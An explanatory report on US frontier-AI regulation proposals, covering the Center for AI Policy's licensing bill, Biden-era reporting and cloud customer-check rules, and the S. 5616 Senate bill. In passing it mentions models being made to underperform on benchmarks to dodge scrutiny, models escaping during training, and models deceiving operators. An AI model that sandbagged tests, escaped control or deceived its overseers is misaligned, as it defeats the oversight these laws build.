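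The center also tied its bill to a larger plan that the State Department had commissioned from Gladstone AI, a company founded by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. Gladstone began work in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and spoke with more than 200 people, including executives at frontier labs and national security officials from several countries, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. The plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), carries a notice that it does not reflect the views of the department or the US government. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page introducing the bill, matches it to "Line of Effort 4" of the plan. The center added that it did not agree with every suggestion in the 284-page document.

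### Levels of concern

*RTFB*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, goes through the bill's provisions in detail by section number. Mowshowitz favors strong rules for frontier models, but he had many criticisms of the bill.

Section 3 of the bill sorts AI systems by how dangerous they could be. A low-concern system has no capability likely to pose a major security risk, and its developer has no duties. The bill's examples of major security risks are faster development of bioweapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous artificial agents. A medium-concern system has a small chance of acquiring a capability that poses such a risk, for example if it turns out somewhat more powerful than its developer expected. A high-concern system already has at least one such capability or is at or very near the frontier of AI development.

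The bill first classifies AI systems by training compute, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. A system whose final training run used less than 10^24 operations would initially count as low-concern. A system at or above that threshold would count as medium-concern unless it met the test for a higher level.

The threshold of 10^24 is a hundredth of the main threshold in President Biden's executive order, and Mowshowitz thought it too low. Heim and colleagues' estimate for the larger threshold implies that about 600 H100 chips would reach the smaller one in 57 days. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, that run would cost roughly $2.5 million, which many companies far from the frontier could afford.

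A medium-concern developer's obligations would be closer to registration than to licensing. Under section 7, it would file a training plan in advance, stating who is training the system, the most computing it will use, the system's purpose, and where it will be trained, including any cloud service. The plan would also have to give the system's final scores on official benchmarks, which Mowshowitz found odd to require before training. The developer would then test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any benchmark that marks a high-concern system, the developer would have to stop training and report to the agency.

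A developer in that position would presumably need a training permit to continue. A decision could take 60 days, during which its chips would sit idle or go to other work. A cautious developer would avoid this wait by applying before starting. A dishonest one would be tempted to make the model do badly on the test, a crime under section 15.

Section 9 adds a fourth level for systems of extremely high concern. The agency would have 12 months after passage to define the level and 30 months to set requirements for deployment. It would have to consider whether a system has been mathematically proven to be robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its makers intend, and whether it is inherently unable to copy itself or help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz doubted that any system powerful enough for this level could meet such tests with current methods, so in practice the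 level would be a ban, with its scope unknown until the agency defines it.

### Four permits

Section 8 requires a separate permit for each of four activities involving high-concern systems. The permits are narrow, as the table shows, and a substantial change requires a new application.

| Permit | What one permit covers | What reviewers would weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of hardware | Customer checks and controls, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
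| Training | One system, with the features declared in the application | Intended capabilities and why they are safe, compute budget and schedule, plans for halting |
| Model weights | One set of weights | Knowledge of customers' real identities, protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | One final version, for a specific set of users | Evidence of alignment, ability to trace, monitor and shut down the system, risk of catastrophic misuse |

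Because officials would decide on a training permit before the model exists, the bill would require the developer to forecast its capabilities. Under section 8(i), an applicant would state the maximum capabilities it intends the system to have, explain why they are safe, and offer a theory predicting how they will develop. It would also say how it will respond if the system departs from the forecast, up to halting training entirely and reporting to the government. Reviewers would examine its plans to keep the model from escaping during training and to detect unauthorized access. Officials could then compare the system with the forecast during training, although some abilities may emerge that developers could not have predicted.

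The deployment permit covers the final version of a model, so a developer could hardly apply before training ended. The finished model could not go on sale while the application was being decided, for which the bill allows 60 days. The training permit has a similar problem, since a developer must apply again to add a feature it did not declare at the outset. Mowshowitz could not tell what would count as a feature and asked Google's Gemini chatbot to interpret the clause. Its speculative answer was that even a new button for clearing the chat history might count, while an improvement in the model's efficiency would not. He pointed out that efficiency matters much more for safety.

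The reviewers would score each application. Under section 8(e), the agency would write and regularly update the scoring rules, and could require precautions such as outside audits, attempts to break into the system, limits on computing use, watermarks and liability insurance. Under section 8(f), the score would also depend on the applicant itself, including its insurance plans, its record at forecasting capabilities, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its safety plans. The bill sets no passing score, so a developer could commit a great deal of money to a training run without knowing what score it needed. Mowshowitz would have replaced many of the scored items with firm requirements.

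### Exemptions, and who decides

Developers of low-concern systems do not have to do anything, and a grandfather clause covers existing systems. For specialized systems, section 8(d) creates a fast-track form of less than two pages. The section's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz accepted the early items on the list but doubted some of the later ones, because a system's risk comes from its underlying capability and the form mainly covers its use. The bill does not set the amounts of application fees, but it exempts research, fast-track and open-source applications from them and calls for support for small businesses.

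The permits would come from a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own AI-related stocks, have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. These rules would make it harder for companies to capture the agency, but they would also keep out most people with recent experience of frontier training. To help compensate, the bill would let the agency hire faster and pay 150 percent of base pay in many posts.

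Under section 10, a randomly chosen panel of three human "AI Judges" would review each application with help from private technical evaluators. The panel could approve it, reject it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The deadline would be 60 days, although the drafters recognized that the agency might lack the staff to meet it. A rejected applicant could go to an appeals board, which could reconsider the case from the beginning, and then to the courts.

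Random selection makes it harder for a company to cultivate a friendly reviewer, but similar applications could get different answers from different panels. Mowshowitz objected more strongly to the appeals. Criminal courts let defendants appeal because the worst mistake in a trial is to punish the innocent. He thought the worst mistake in licensing would be to approve a dangerous model, and the bill gives the company several chances to win approval. Jules Robins, who read the bill when Mowshowitz asked for volunteers, was more satisfied because a second official would have legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough.

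### Chips, data centers and customers

The model law imposes duties on compute suppliers through a registry that tracks chips and a hardware permit that covers the facility where the chips run.

Section 12 would require high-performance AI hardware to be tracked. The most concrete account of the registry comes from a critic of the bill, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. By his account, anyone who bought, sold, gave away, received, traded or transported even one covered chip without filing the required form would commit a crime. A chip maker would have to file as a seller and a cloud provider as a buyer. Read literally, the word "transport" would also cover the company that drives the chips from one to the other. Chilson opposes the bill, but he was quoting it, and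 the center did not dispute this part when it replied to him.

Mowshowitz, who supports monitoring hardware, complained that section 12 needed to be more specific about which chips count. A definition limited to data-center accelerators would mostly affect large firms that already keep sales records. If the definition included gaming graphics cards, someone who sold a used card online without filing a form would be breaking the law.

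The form records a sale, and according to Chilson the seller does not need the government's approval. The agency could still use the forms to help enforce the permits. It could add them up to see who held enough chips for a frontier training run, and ask any holder without a hardware permit to explain. This would cover companies that own their chips, such as Google and Meta, which a rule about cloud customers would miss. The forms would not show what the chips were being used for.

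The hardware permit appears to bind the operator of a data center, since the applicant's plan for checking customers is one of the factors the review panel weighs under section 8(g). The section does not list the questions an operator must ask. The operator would propose its own checks, and the panel would judge them and might add conditions such as an audit or a cap on computing use, so two cloud providers could have different duties. A weak plan would lower an applicant's score and could lead to denial of the permit. An operator that knowingly broke its permit conditions would commit a felony.

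Mowshowitz's summary includes no requirement that the operator see a customer's training permit before renting out chips, though such a check would be central to a license tied to computing power. The closest rule, Section 8(h), concerns model weights and has reviewers consider whether the holder limits access to people with the proper permits. The bill lets the agency require other precautions, so the agency could add a similar condition to a cloud provider's hardware permit, but it would not have to.

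Cloud providers might have found the permit's narrow scope more burdensome than the customer checks. Each permit covers one collection of hardware, and the holder must apply again to change or expand that collection substantially. Large providers add chips all the time. Mowshowitz thought the rule was reasonable if applications with no problems were approved quickly and cheaply, which would be difficult for a new agency.

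Robins cited research at Google suggesting that developers might train a frontier model across scattered machines without stockpiling specialized chips. He worried that regulators would then be unable to find them through either the registry or the hardware permit. Mowshowitz agreed that this could happen in time, but expected the method to stay too inefficient for dangerous models for a while.

### Liability and prison terms

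Section 14 gives AI developers a duty of care and makes them strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Victims and the government could both sue, and courts could add punitive damages. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. The bill has an exception for bona fide errors, but a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misalignment. Mowshowitz supports strict liability in principle but suspected that this version went too far.

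The criminal penalties in section 15 apply mainly to people who act knowingly. It would be a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, to train a model after the agency refuses a permit, knowingly violate a permit's conditions, lie on an application, or ignore an emergency order. Lesser offenses, punishable by six months to a year, include using or improving a frontier model without a permit, knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application, and deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to avoid scrutiny.

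A company that trains after being refused a permit commits a felony, while one that never applies seems to commit only a misdemeanor, so someone planning to break the law would do better not to apply. Mowshowitz noticed this, and he also thought that faking a benchmark score should be a felony, since the system of levels depends on honest scores. The agency's staff could also face prosecution for willfully refusing to perform their duties under the act.

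### The argument over emergency powers

Section 16 would let the president declare an emergency of up to a year over an AI-related national security risk, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, order developers to stop work, seize model weights, limit access to hardware and impose a general moratorium. It could also take any other action consistent with the act that the administrator considers necessary against an imminent major security risk.

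Chilson called these powers dictatorial. He wrote that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months without the president, and in a declared emergency could destroy hardware and software and have guards take over facilities. Green-Lowe replied on the center's website, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. This corrects Chilson on how long the administrator could act alone, but a two-month shutdown would still be very expensive, since that is long enough for a very large training run. Green-Lowe did not dispute the powers to seize facilities and destroy hardware and software.

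Mowshowitz defended the section by asking what the president should do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat if no such law existed. He argued that waiting for Congress would take too long, and he suspected that a president would act anyway, without any rules. That is a good argument for a power to stop a particular system quickly, but a much weaker one for a general moratorium or for a year of emergency rule before Congress has to vote. The catch-all clause is the hardest part to defend, because the official who would use the power also decides what is necessary.

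Section 6, on how the agency makes rules, drew an equally angry response. Chilson, who called the bill "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career, posted six paragraphs of the section online. Mowshowitz had at first asked Gemini to summarize the section, but he went back to it after Chilson's post.

Several of the bill's provisions weaken the checks on the agency. Under the Congressional Review Act, a major rule normally waits 60 days before it takes effect, and Congress can cancel it by joint resolution. The bill allows the administrator to skip the wait when delay would create a major security risk, but it expressly lets Congress cancel the rule afterward. Chilson's claim in Reason that the bill tried to exempt the administrator from the act is therefore only partly right.

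Chilson's objection to the bill's next paragraph was stronger. An agency may not reissue a rule in substantially the same form after Congress has cancelled it, but the bill would treat a rule as different if one material threshold or consequence had changed by 20 percent. If Congress cancelled a rule that applied above 10^25 operations, the agency could reissue it with a threshold of 8 × 10^24, which would cover more systems than the version Congress had rejected. Mowshowitz agreed that this paragraph should be removed.

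The bill also makes strict rules harder to undo than lenient ones. A court could not weaken or set aside a rule that tightened the requirements without clear and convincing evidence that doing so would be safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Section 8(c) requires the administrator to check every year whether the thresholds for high-concern systems are adequate, and Mowshowitz wanted the review to also cover whether they were still necessary. Chilson called this a one-way ratchet, which seems fair. The center could answer that being too lenient might be an irreversible mistake, but compute thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve, and some of the systems they cover will turn out to be harmless.

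Other critics thought the bill was unconstitutional. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a system of prior restraint, in which people must get government permission before they speak or publish. Mowshowitz dismissed this as the kind of thing Cato always says, without addressing the argument. The objection is strongest against the permits for weights and deployment, because releasing a model's weights looks more like publishing than running a data center does. Mowshowitz also asked an acquaintance with experience of passing legislation to read the bill cold. The acquaintance called it "a very good v1" and thought its biggest mistake was creating a new agency when an existing one could do the work. Hawley and Blumenthal chose an existing agency, the Department of Energy, for their testing bill the following year.

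### Small and open-weight developers

Chilson claimed that the bill would govern AI systems "from weather forecasting to weapons." Green-Lowe replied that it explicitly exempts weather models. Mowshowitz's reading falls between the two, with weather forecasting on the fast-track list. On that reading, the developer of a large weather model would fill in a short form and pay no fee, while a small model would fall below 10^24 operations and need no form or permit.

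For a small company building a general-purpose model, training at the medium level requires a plan and a monthly test, which a company that can rent 600 chips for two months can presumably manage. At the high level, the fee exemptions would matter much less than the scoring. Reviewers would reward a record of accurate forecasts, a good reputation and ample resources, and a newcomer may have none of these. Mowshowitz suggested that an administration might use the reputation factor to lock out newcomers, or to deny a permit to someone it disliked, such as Elon Musk. He saw no easy way around this, since officials who could apply only fixed rules would have to make them much stricter to stop developers who followed the letter of the rules but ignored their purpose.

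According to Chilson, open-source projects would have to verify every user's identity and make sure that each had a legitimate interest in the system. Green-Lowe answered that these projects would pay no application fees and that the agency must apply its rules to them fairly, but neither point contradicts the claim about tracking users. FXStreet's *AI safety group proposes criminal liability on developers* (2024) reported that Marc Ross, Green-Lowe's communications director, had announced on the day of publication that the bill would "clamp down on open-source models."

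Section 8(k) forbids automatic decisions about open models and requires reviewers to weigh their benefits as well as the risk that nobody could withdraw a dangerous one. Mowshowitz thought the rest of section 8 made this a formality. A developer that publishes its weights cannot trace users, keep the model out of particular countries, prevent modifications or shut the system down, and users can remove its safety training. By his count, such a model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment. He approved, arguing that if high-concern models are dangerous, any serious rules would keep their weights private. The critics were therefore right about what the bill would do to open release at the frontier, and they disagreed with its supporters about how dangerous the models are. Open developers below the high-concern level would not have needed a permit.

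### The 2025 version, and the end of the center

The 2024 bill had no congressional sponsor when it came out, according to a Politico report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a LessWrong post. It still had none when Chilson wrote his article. On April 29, 2025, the center proposed a narrower model law, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It would apply only to the largest general-purpose systems and would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, as well as makers of narrow AI with limited applications (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The 600-chip run that would have brought a company under the 2024 bill costs about a quarter of one percent of $1 billion, at the same assumed price of $3 an hour.

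The announcement mentions only a deployment permit. To get one, a developer would need independent private auditors to confirm that its safeguards against catastrophic outcomes were adequate. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand further safeguards. This moves the government's decision from the start of training to the release of the model, when there is something to test, but gives up the chance to act before a dangerous model exists. It also shifts much of the technical work to the private sector.

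The 2025 bill kept duties on hardware and would set minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks at AI data centers. A fixed minimum is easier for an operator to plan for than a scored application, and it applies equally to competitors. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) still lists hardware monitoring among the bill's main policies, although the announcement does not mention a registry of chips or a form for each sale. The bill also kept the emergency powers and added compensation for innocent parties, which would matter to a cloud provider that lost the use of its chips because of a customer's model.

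The announcement names no sponsor. On its model legislation page, the center acknowledged that the bill was "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing in mid-2025, but said it was roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. It invited congressional offices to use any part of the bill without crediting the center, and offered a separate plan with three smaller policies for offices that found the bill too ambitious.

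The center ran out of money that year. In an appeal to donors, Green-Lowe wrote that the traditional funders had turned it down and that it would have to close within 30 days unless it raised more. Soon afterward *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that the center had shut down for lack of funding. A postmortem, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, blames both the center's hiring mistakes and funders, who in its account set too high a bar for advocacy and preferred to pay for research.

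## Reports and customer checks by chip makers, data centers and cloud providers

The Center for AI Policy's model law would have required a record of every sale of an advanced AI chip and a permit for the data center that ran it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, had already imposed lighter requirements. It made developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters report to the Commerce Department, and it told the department to write rules requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. In December 2024 five senators introduced a bill that would have placed similar duties on suppliers and let officials block the release of a dangerous model. Neither the order nor the bill would have required suppliers to refuse developers who lacked government approval.

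### What the president could order without Congress

Biden had no licensing law, so he relied on two older statutes. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information from American companies to judge whether industry can support the national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The order bases the duties of developers and cluster owners on the Defense Production Act, and those of cloud providers with foreign customers on the emergency powers act (Federal Register, 2023). The customer checks therefore excluded American customers from the start.

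The reports from developers covered "dual-use foundation models," the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. Developers had to keep the government informed about their training activities, who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected the training and the weights from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

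Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order did not require the owner to say who was using the cluster.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order used these thresholds:

- For models, more than 10^26 operations of training compute, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.
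- For clusters, a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, in machines that sit in one data center and exchange data at more than 100 gigabits per second.

A cluster at the threshold would hold about 100,000 H100 chips, well above the 60,000 that Heim and colleagues estimated for a run of 10^26 operations.

Section 4.2(c) of the order told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order itself put no immediate duty on providers. Each report would identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. Providers would also have to bar any foreign reseller, a company that rents American computing power and sells it on, unless the reseller filed the same reports about its own customers. A reseller could lose its supply of computing power for failing to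 report, whether or not anyone had approved the training.

The interim test for these foreign training runs required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Under a literal reading, a foreign customer could have rented 60,000 H100s for two months and trained a model above 10^26 operations without giving its provider anything to report, because the cluster would have been too small. Commerce could have closed this gap when it set its own conditions.

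### The cloud rule of January 2024

On January 29, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal for cloud providers, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It combined Biden's instructions with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021. Trump's order told Commerce to make providers identify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers rent American servers, use them briefly and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. Biden's order added requirements covering AI training and foreign resellers.

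Because of this history, the proposed identity check had no minimum size. It applied to any foreign customer of any American company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It also covered free trials and services that speed up the delivery of web pages. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which do not resell cloud services.

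Each provider would write its own Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the IP addresses the customer would use to access the account. It would then verify the customer's identity, using documents or other methods, and do the same for each foreign beneficial owner, meaning someone who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

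For American customers, the provider would only have to collect enough information to establish that they and their owners were American. But if a foreigner owned a quarter of a California startup, for example, the provider would have to verify that owner's identity.

Under the proposal, each provider's program would have to state when it would refuse to open an account for a customer whose identity it could not establish, what the customer could do while the checks continued, and when it would close an existing account. Each provider would set these details itself. Because the ground for refusal was doubt about identity, a foreign company that identified itself honestly could still train a frontier model.

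A provider would have to report a transaction if it knew the transaction could let a foreign customer train a model the rule covered. The broad definition of knowledge included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer if a provider deliberately avoided finding out. A provider would also have to describe to Commerce the tools it used to detect such training runs, and would violate the rule if it failed to report one it should have known about. Commerce left the threshold for covered models to later interpretive rules. It also asked for suggestions of "red flags" that would create a presumption that a customer was training a covered model. The usage patterns Heim and colleagues would use to recognize a large training run would have been obvious candidates.

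The strongest power in the proposal came from the 2021 order. After an investigation, the secretary of commerce could make providers close or restrict the accounts of a particular foreigner, or of all customers from a country that was the source of a significant amount of malicious cyber activity. The measure would take effect 30 days after publication. This blacklist is the reverse of a license, because foreign customers may buy unless the government has named them.

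### The reporting rule of September 2024

Commerce began collecting reports from developers before it had a permanent rule. On January 26, 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register on September 11, proposed making the reports regular.

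Under the reporting rule, an American company or individual would email the Bureau of Industry and Security each quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations, and about any cluster above 10^20 operations per second that it had acquired or built. The notice would also cover plans for the next six months. A company that intended to start a large run in August, for example, would have to report it by April 15. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about security, ownership of the weights and test results. If it left something out, it would have 14 days to file a corrected version. A company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

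The revision also raised the minimum networking speed for a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the phrase about a single data center, so several connected buildings might count as one cluster. It specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, as is usual in the industry. A company that counted this as one operation would report half the training compute and might conclude that it was under the threshold.

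Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which is roughly two months of one employee's time. The upper estimate for the cloud rule was 1,837 companies. The burden of a rule depends heavily on whether the regulator starts from the size of the computing job or, as in the cloud rule, the nationality of the customer.

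The Defense Production Act is about supplying the armed forces, so Commerce could not justify the rule just by saying that frontier models were dangerous and that it wanted to monitor them. It argued that weapons makers and cybersecurity firms would need to build these models into their products, and that the government had to know which models existed, whether they were reliable, and whether hostile actors could steal them or use them to make weapons. It also said the information might lead the government to encourage more development.

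A company that filed its notice could start training without waiting for the bureau's questions, and the rule gave the bureau no power to object. The rule placed no duties on chip makers for selling chips. A cloud provider would have to report a large cluster but not volunteer the names of the customers who rented it. The bureau could probably have asked for those names, since the proposed list of topics for its questions was open-ended.

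### What was left after January 2025

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Neither proposed rule had taken effect. The reporting rule and the parts of the cloud rule about AI training and resellers were meant to carry out the rescinded order.

The identity check had a firmer legal basis because it came from the 2021 order, which Trump had signed himself and which stayed in force after he rescinded Biden's order. Commerce could still use that order to require providers to identify foreign customers, but would have needed another authority to make them report training runs. The Defense Production Act also stayed in place, so a later president could revive the reports from developers and cluster owners with a new order, which the next president could also cancel.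 Trump's order on frontier models, 14409 of June 2026, expanded voluntary oversight but, according to the Congressional Research Service, did not require licensing or preclearance.

### The Senate framework of April 2024

Only Congress could make suppliers' duties lasting and tie them to a decision about the model itself. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) proposed that it do both. Their *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks* covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats but not consumer protection or job losses, which the Blumenthal–Hawley framework included.

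The framework would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for risky fields such as bioengineering. Companies selling or renting out large amounts of computing hardware would have to report large purchases and large users, and vet their customers, particularly foreign ones. Developers would have to notify an oversight body before starting a training run and build in safeguards. They would also need a license before releasing a model, which would depend only on whether the model had enough protection against the named threats. The senators left open whether the oversight body should be a new agency, an existing department or a committee drawn from several.

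Under this plan, a developer would have needed a license to release a model but not to train one. The framework's hardware duties would have let the oversight body compare developers' notices with suppliers' reports, and ask questions when a supplier reported a very large user who had given no notice.

### The definitions in S. 5616

Romney introduced the bill version, S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024, two weeks before the Congress ended. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had joined the original four senators. Romney, who was about to retire, said he hoped the bill would "serve as a starting point for discussion," according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Hassan's office.

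The bill has three definitions that decide who owes what:

| Term in the bill | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Covered frontier AI model | Training compute above 10^26 operations; general-purpose, or designed for biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities; and accessible to users in the United States |
| Covered data center | Machines at one site with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, including those linked at over 100 gigabits per second for training covered models |
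| Covered integrated circuits | Chips in export control categories 3A090 and 3A001, and computers and other products in 4A090 and 4A003 |

The bill's chip definition uses categories from Commerce's export control list. Two of them, 3A090 and 4A090, cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The other two are older and broader categories of electronics and computers, so the bill would also have applied to some sellers with no connection to frontier AI.

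A covered model must be accessible to users in the United States, but a model still in training is normally accessible only to its developer. This requirement fits awkwardly with the bill's definition of a developer, which includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run of a covered model, so the senators clearly meant to reach developers early. A company that trained a powerful model and used it only in its own offices could argue that the model was never covered. A court might disagree, since the company's employees are also users in the United States.

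The secretary of commerce would recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models can do, but only Congress could adopt them.

### What suppliers would have reported

Owners of covered data centers would have to report their names and the facilities' locations. Biden's order also required owners to report each facility's computing power. Since only facilities above 10^20 operations per second are covered, the government would know a site's minimum capacity, but not whether it held 100,000 H100s or a million.

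Cloud providers and sellers of covered chips would have to follow "know-your-customer" standards when dealing with foreign persons. They would have to collect each customer's name, its internet address (if any), information about its ultimate owners, and the place where it would use the product. They would also have to keep and protect this information, and identify and report potential customers or transactions that could pose national security risks. Each supplier would report to Commerce on how it was following the standards.

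The bill's location requirement is useful for chips, which a buyer can ship to a third country after the sale, but less useful for cloud services, because a customer in one country can use a data center in another.

The bill went further than Commerce's 2024 rules by including chip sellers, which had no duties under either rule. Under those rules, a foreign customer who bought chips outright would never have appeared in a cloud provider's records. American buyers would still not have appeared in anyone's records, because the bill's required checks apply only to foreign persons and it treats any company organized under American law as a United States person. A foreign firm could therefore set up a Delaware subsidiary and buy through it. Commerce's cloud rule would have been harder to get around this way because it took account of who owned the customer.

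### The review office and its deadlines

S. 5616 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department within 180 days of enactment. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would have led the office, and the bill would have authorized $50 million to fund it. The under secretary could have appointed up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on hiring and pay. Eight other agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more.

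The office would have one year from enactment to write the customer standards, the rules for testing models, the reporting procedures and the regulations for reviewing releases. If it took its full 180 days to open, it would have about six months left to write them.

Developers would have to follow the office's standards for adversarial testing during training and cybersecurity standards set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and report on how they were doing both. The office could not refuse a training run or require approval before one began. At most, it could fine a developer for ignoring the standards or have the attorney general ask a court for "appropriate relief," which might include an order to stop.

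The office would have much more power over release. Before deploying a covered model, a developer would run an evaluation designed by the office (the sponsors called it a "take-home test") and send in the results. The evaluation would measure how much the model increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks compared with what a person could do without a covered model. The under secretary could not require tests for anything else. For example, the office could not act solely because a model deceived its operators.

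After receiving notice, the under secretary could decide to review the model and would then have 90 days to do so. If the safeguards were inadequate, the under secretary could prohibit deployment, but would have to explain why and tell the developer within five days of finishing the review. The developer could submit new material and get another review within 90 days, or appeal to the secretary of commerce, who would also have 90 days. A developer that lost at every stage would spend about nine months, not counting the time to prepare each request.

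The sponsors promised "a presumption of approval," according to Hassan's office. The phrase does not appear in the bill, but the bill works that way. If the under secretary does not open a review, or opens one and does not prohibit the model, the developer needs nothing further to release it. S. 5616 therefore does not require a license in the strict sense, although the framework behind it had used the word.

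The senators compared the review to CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign takeovers of American companies for security risks. They may not have noticed a gap in the timing. S. 5616 requires a developer to test its model and notify the office before deploying it, but does not expressly require it to wait after giving notice. The ban in section 9 applies only to a model that the under secretary has already prohibited. On a literal reading, a company could release its model the day after sending its notice and learn of the prohibition three months later. A late prohibition would still have some effect on a model that customers reach through the company's servers, but almost none on one whose weights the company had published. The secretary could have fixed this by regulation, because the bill allows rules on timelines.

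Under Section 9 of the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Anyone who failed to comply with the act or its regulations, including suppliers, could be fined up to $1 million a day. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 used the same figure as a minimum. Because the figure is only a maximum in the earlier act, the office could fine a small chip reseller a few thousand dollars for filing its report late, which the 2025 bill's formula would not allow.

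### Whether a supplier must refuse

Under each of these measures, a cloud provider could legally rent 60,000 H100s to a developer with no government approval. An American developer would not trigger the customer checks. A foreign developer would have to identify itself, and the provider might have to report it, before the rental went ahead.

| | Cloud rule, January 2024 | Reporting rule, September 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
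|---|---|---|---|
| Data center owners | No separate duty | Report clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Report location and owner above the same level |
| Cloud providers | Identify foreign customers; report their large training runs | Report their own clusters | Identify foreign customers; report risky ones |
| Chip sellers | No duty | No duty | Identify foreign customers; report risky ones |
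| Whom suppliers must refuse | Customers they cannot identify, by their own rules; foreigners whom Commerce bars; resellers without proper checks | No one | No one named |

The bill leaves the under secretary some room to go further. It sets only minimum requirements for the customer standards, so the office might have added a rule that suppliers turn away certain foreign customers. A rule against supplying unapproved developers would have been much harder to justify under the bill, which creates no approval for training that a developer could have shown its provider.

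The office could prohibit the release of a model, but the bill defines deployment as an action by the developer. A cloud provider that hosted a prohibited model for a customer would not be deploying it, and the criminal penalty would apply to the developer. The bill also has no procedure for telling providers which models are prohibited. The government might persuade a court to order the provider to stop hosting the model, but that would be slower than a rule requiring providers to check whether models are prohibited.

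This leaves a regulator with information and little leverage over suppliers. The information is still useful, particularly if a developer and its cloud provider must both report the same run, because the developer may then hesitate to hide it. The 2024 rules would not have provided that cross-check. Under the reporting rule, American developers would have reported their own runs, and under the cloud rule, providers would have reported only the runs of foreign customers. If an American developer did not report a run, its provider would not have had to report it either, even though most of the models that worried the senators came from the United States.

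### The case for checking customers by the amount they use

In October 2023, AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the main case for customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They argued that checks on cloud customers would do more than controls on chip sales, because a government has little control over chips after they are sold but can regulate how much computing a customer rents, and the provider can cut off access at any time. Customer checks would also close a gap in the export rules, since a foreign company barred from buying advanced chips might still rent them.

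Egan and Heim wanted the government to set a compute threshold with industry's help and update it as the technology changed, so that the checks would catch frontier development and leave other customers alone. A dedicated government unit would design and enforce the scheme, and the United States would try to get other countries to adopt matching rules. They also thought the scheme would help a government that had not yet decided how to regulate AI, by giving it early warning of sudden advances and letting it learn how the industry works.

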